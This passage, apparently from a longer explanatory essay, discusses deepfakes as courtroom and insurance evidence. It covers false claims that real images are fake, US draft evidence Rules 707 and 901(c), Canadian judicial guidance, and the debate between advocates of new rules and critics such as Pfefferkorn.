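Asking for the original file or sending someone to see the car delays an honest claimant by a few days. An accusation may do much more harm, so it should require much stronger evidence. A handler with proven accuracy on current generators deserves more trust, but the insurer would have to test the handler to establish that accuracy. It also makes sense to treat a specific observation, such as "the number plate differs from the policy," differently from a bare verdict such as "it looks like AI," because a supervisor can check the observation.

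### When people call a real picture fake

People can dismiss real evidence by claiming it is a deepfake, a tactic lawyers call the liar's dividend or the deepfake defence. In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a large crowd greeting Kamala Harris at an airport near Detroit was an AI fake. *Deepest Fakes* (Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky, 2026) cites this claim as an example of how deepfakes can affect the news even when nobody has made one.

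As evidence that the photograph was fake, Trump said that the shiny surface of Harris's plane showed no reflection of a crowd. Courses on spotting fakes teach people to look for this kind of flaw. But other photographs and live video showed the crowd, and journalists at the airport reported it. A second photographer's picture settled the matter quickly, without anyone having to work out the angles of the reflection.

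The Detroit crowd was easy to verify because thousands of people were there. A woman who records a threat in her own kitchen may have only that file and no other witness. If the man in the recording says it is synthetic, she has no second recording to compare it with, so unsupported denials would mainly harm people like her.

Judges seem unwilling to accept bare denials. Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges*, which describes a 2026 survey of federal judges, concludes that the word "deepfake" alone would not help a litigant in most courtrooms. Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, reports that an Ontario court took a similar position in *R. v. Medow* (2025). The court accepted that deepfake technology was improving but rejected unsupported claims that police had manipulated body-camera footage.

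### Where the proposed rules stand

As of December 2026, American federal courts had no special rule for deepfakes. The evidence committee had drafted two rules on AI, but neither was in force.

Proposed Rule 707 concerns evidence that a party openly presents as AI output. It would cover a detector's report that a video is synthetic, if nobody called an expert to explain it. Under the current draft, the party would have to show that the output meets Rule 702's reliability requirements, and would ordinarily need an expert to do so. In its draft note, the committee tells judges to ask whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, and whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it. A detector tested only on older generators might well fail to meet the reliability requirements.

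The committee published an earlier version for comment in August 2025. Many commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad, and some saw no problem that needed solving yet. In May 2026 the committee narrowed the rule to artificial intelligence, but decided to hear from technical experts before publishing it again.

Under proposed Rule 901(c), a party who challenges an item of evidence as fake would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI had fabricated it, at least in part. The side offering the item would then have to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. A witness's familiarity with a voice would usually no longer be enough at that stage because, as the committee acknowledges in its draft note, a witness "with knowledge" can sincerely believe that a deepfake is genuine.

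The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, has proposed listing facts that could support a challenge. Brinsa counts eight, such as inconsistent timestamps, a missing original file and independent evidence that contradicts the item, and notes that at most two concern anything a person could see or hear in the item. So the people drafting the rule expect most of the useful evidence to come from something other than looking at or listening to the item.

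As of May, the committee planned to perfect the text of 901(c) and keep it ready in case courts need it. It took up the subject again at its October meeting in Boston. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider AI project. The parent committee, which would have to approve either draft for publication, next meets on 5 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Appellate Rules Committee Sets October Hybrid Meeting Date*. Even if it published a draft in August 2027, the rule would not take effect before December 2029 under the usual timetable.

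Canada is relying on existing evidence law while also drafting new rules. In guidance that creates no new law, the Canadian Judicial Council tells judges to apply existing principles, such as chain of custody (the record of who has held an item) and cross-examination. It says judges should not accept a claim that evidence is synthetic just because the technology exists, but should not dismiss the claim out of hand either. Ontario's Civil Rules Committee is drafting specific rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes for civil cases. It expected to have the text in November 2026, according to Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*.

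### Are new rules necessary?

Those who want new rules argue that deepfakes have changed both the cost and the quality of forgery. Retired federal judge Paul Grimm, who proposed an early version of 901(c) with law professor Maura Grossman, told Law360 that there has never been "fake evidence that so many people could produce so convincingly" (*Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*). Delfino (2025), a law professor who submitted her own proposal to the committee, argues that witness testimony and metadata checks may no longer be enough to detect AI manipulation. Wang and colleagues would make it easier to challenge an item than the committee's draft does, requiring only a "specific, articulable basis" for suspicion before the other side must prove authenticity.

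Pfefferkorn replies that courts have dealt with forgery for as long as they have existed, including double-exposed photographs in the 1860s. She thinks the present rules are flexible enough and sees little sign of the predicted flood of deepfakes. Lawyers risk their licences if they knowingly offer false evidence, and judges have caught the few fakes that people without lawyers have tried to use. The survey of federal judges supports her point about how few deepfakes have appeared. Only 15 of the 931 who responded said anyone in their court had challenged a photograph, video or recording as a deepfake, and only five of those 15 thought the committee should consider changing the rules.

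However, the survey counted challenges, and a convincing fake may never be challenged. Pfefferkorn knows only about the fakes that judges caught. The survey also left out state courts, and Brinsa cites a Virginia judge who called family cases a hotbed for fabricated images.

Diamantis and colleagues defend the existing process even in the worst case, a "deepest fake" that nobody can distinguish from a real recording by any technical means. They argue that courts would then treat recordings as they have long treated testimony, which anyone can also easily invent. Lawyers would ask who made the recording, who kept it, who gains from it and whether other evidence agrees. Jurors would learn not to trust video automatically.

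This argument is persuasive about which questions to ask, and Wang and colleagues' experiment doesn't refute it, because their participants judged isolated items, whereas jurors hear witnesses and arguments. But its view of jurors is optimistic. When Müller and Choong repeated voice tests after five years, listeners were more suspicious of all recordings and worse at telling real from fake. Those listeners also had no context, so the result doesn't show how jurors would behave at a trial, but it does suggest that greater awareness alone won't improve jurors' judgment.

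Adversarial testing also works only if an adversary has the time and money to do it. Brinsa describes a Texas case in which a confidential informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material that led to a federal indictment before any trial could test the evidence. The government later dropped the charges, and the truth came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has shown that AI made the material, and nothing in the public record suggests that a forensic examination exposed it as fake.

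The draft rule, 901(c), wouldn't have helped much at that stage either, because it would apply only after someone had found reason to challenge the item. It would mainly affect cases in which the challenger has some evidence of fabrication but can't prove it. The judge would usually send such an item to the jury under the present rule, but would exclude it under the draft unless the side offering it could show that it was probably real. That seems better when the item is a recording with no known history, since the jury would otherwise have to judge it largely by eye and ear.

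The draft would also burden honest people. Pfefferkorn worries that courts may come to expect provenance records, which some people can get only by buying a special camera, such as a $9,000 model she cites. Jurors might then distrust an ordinary phone video because it lacks a record, even though most genuine videos lack one. If judges adopt the stricter standard, they will need to accept cheaper proof of a file's history, such as the phone itself, the original message or testimony from someone who saw the recording made.
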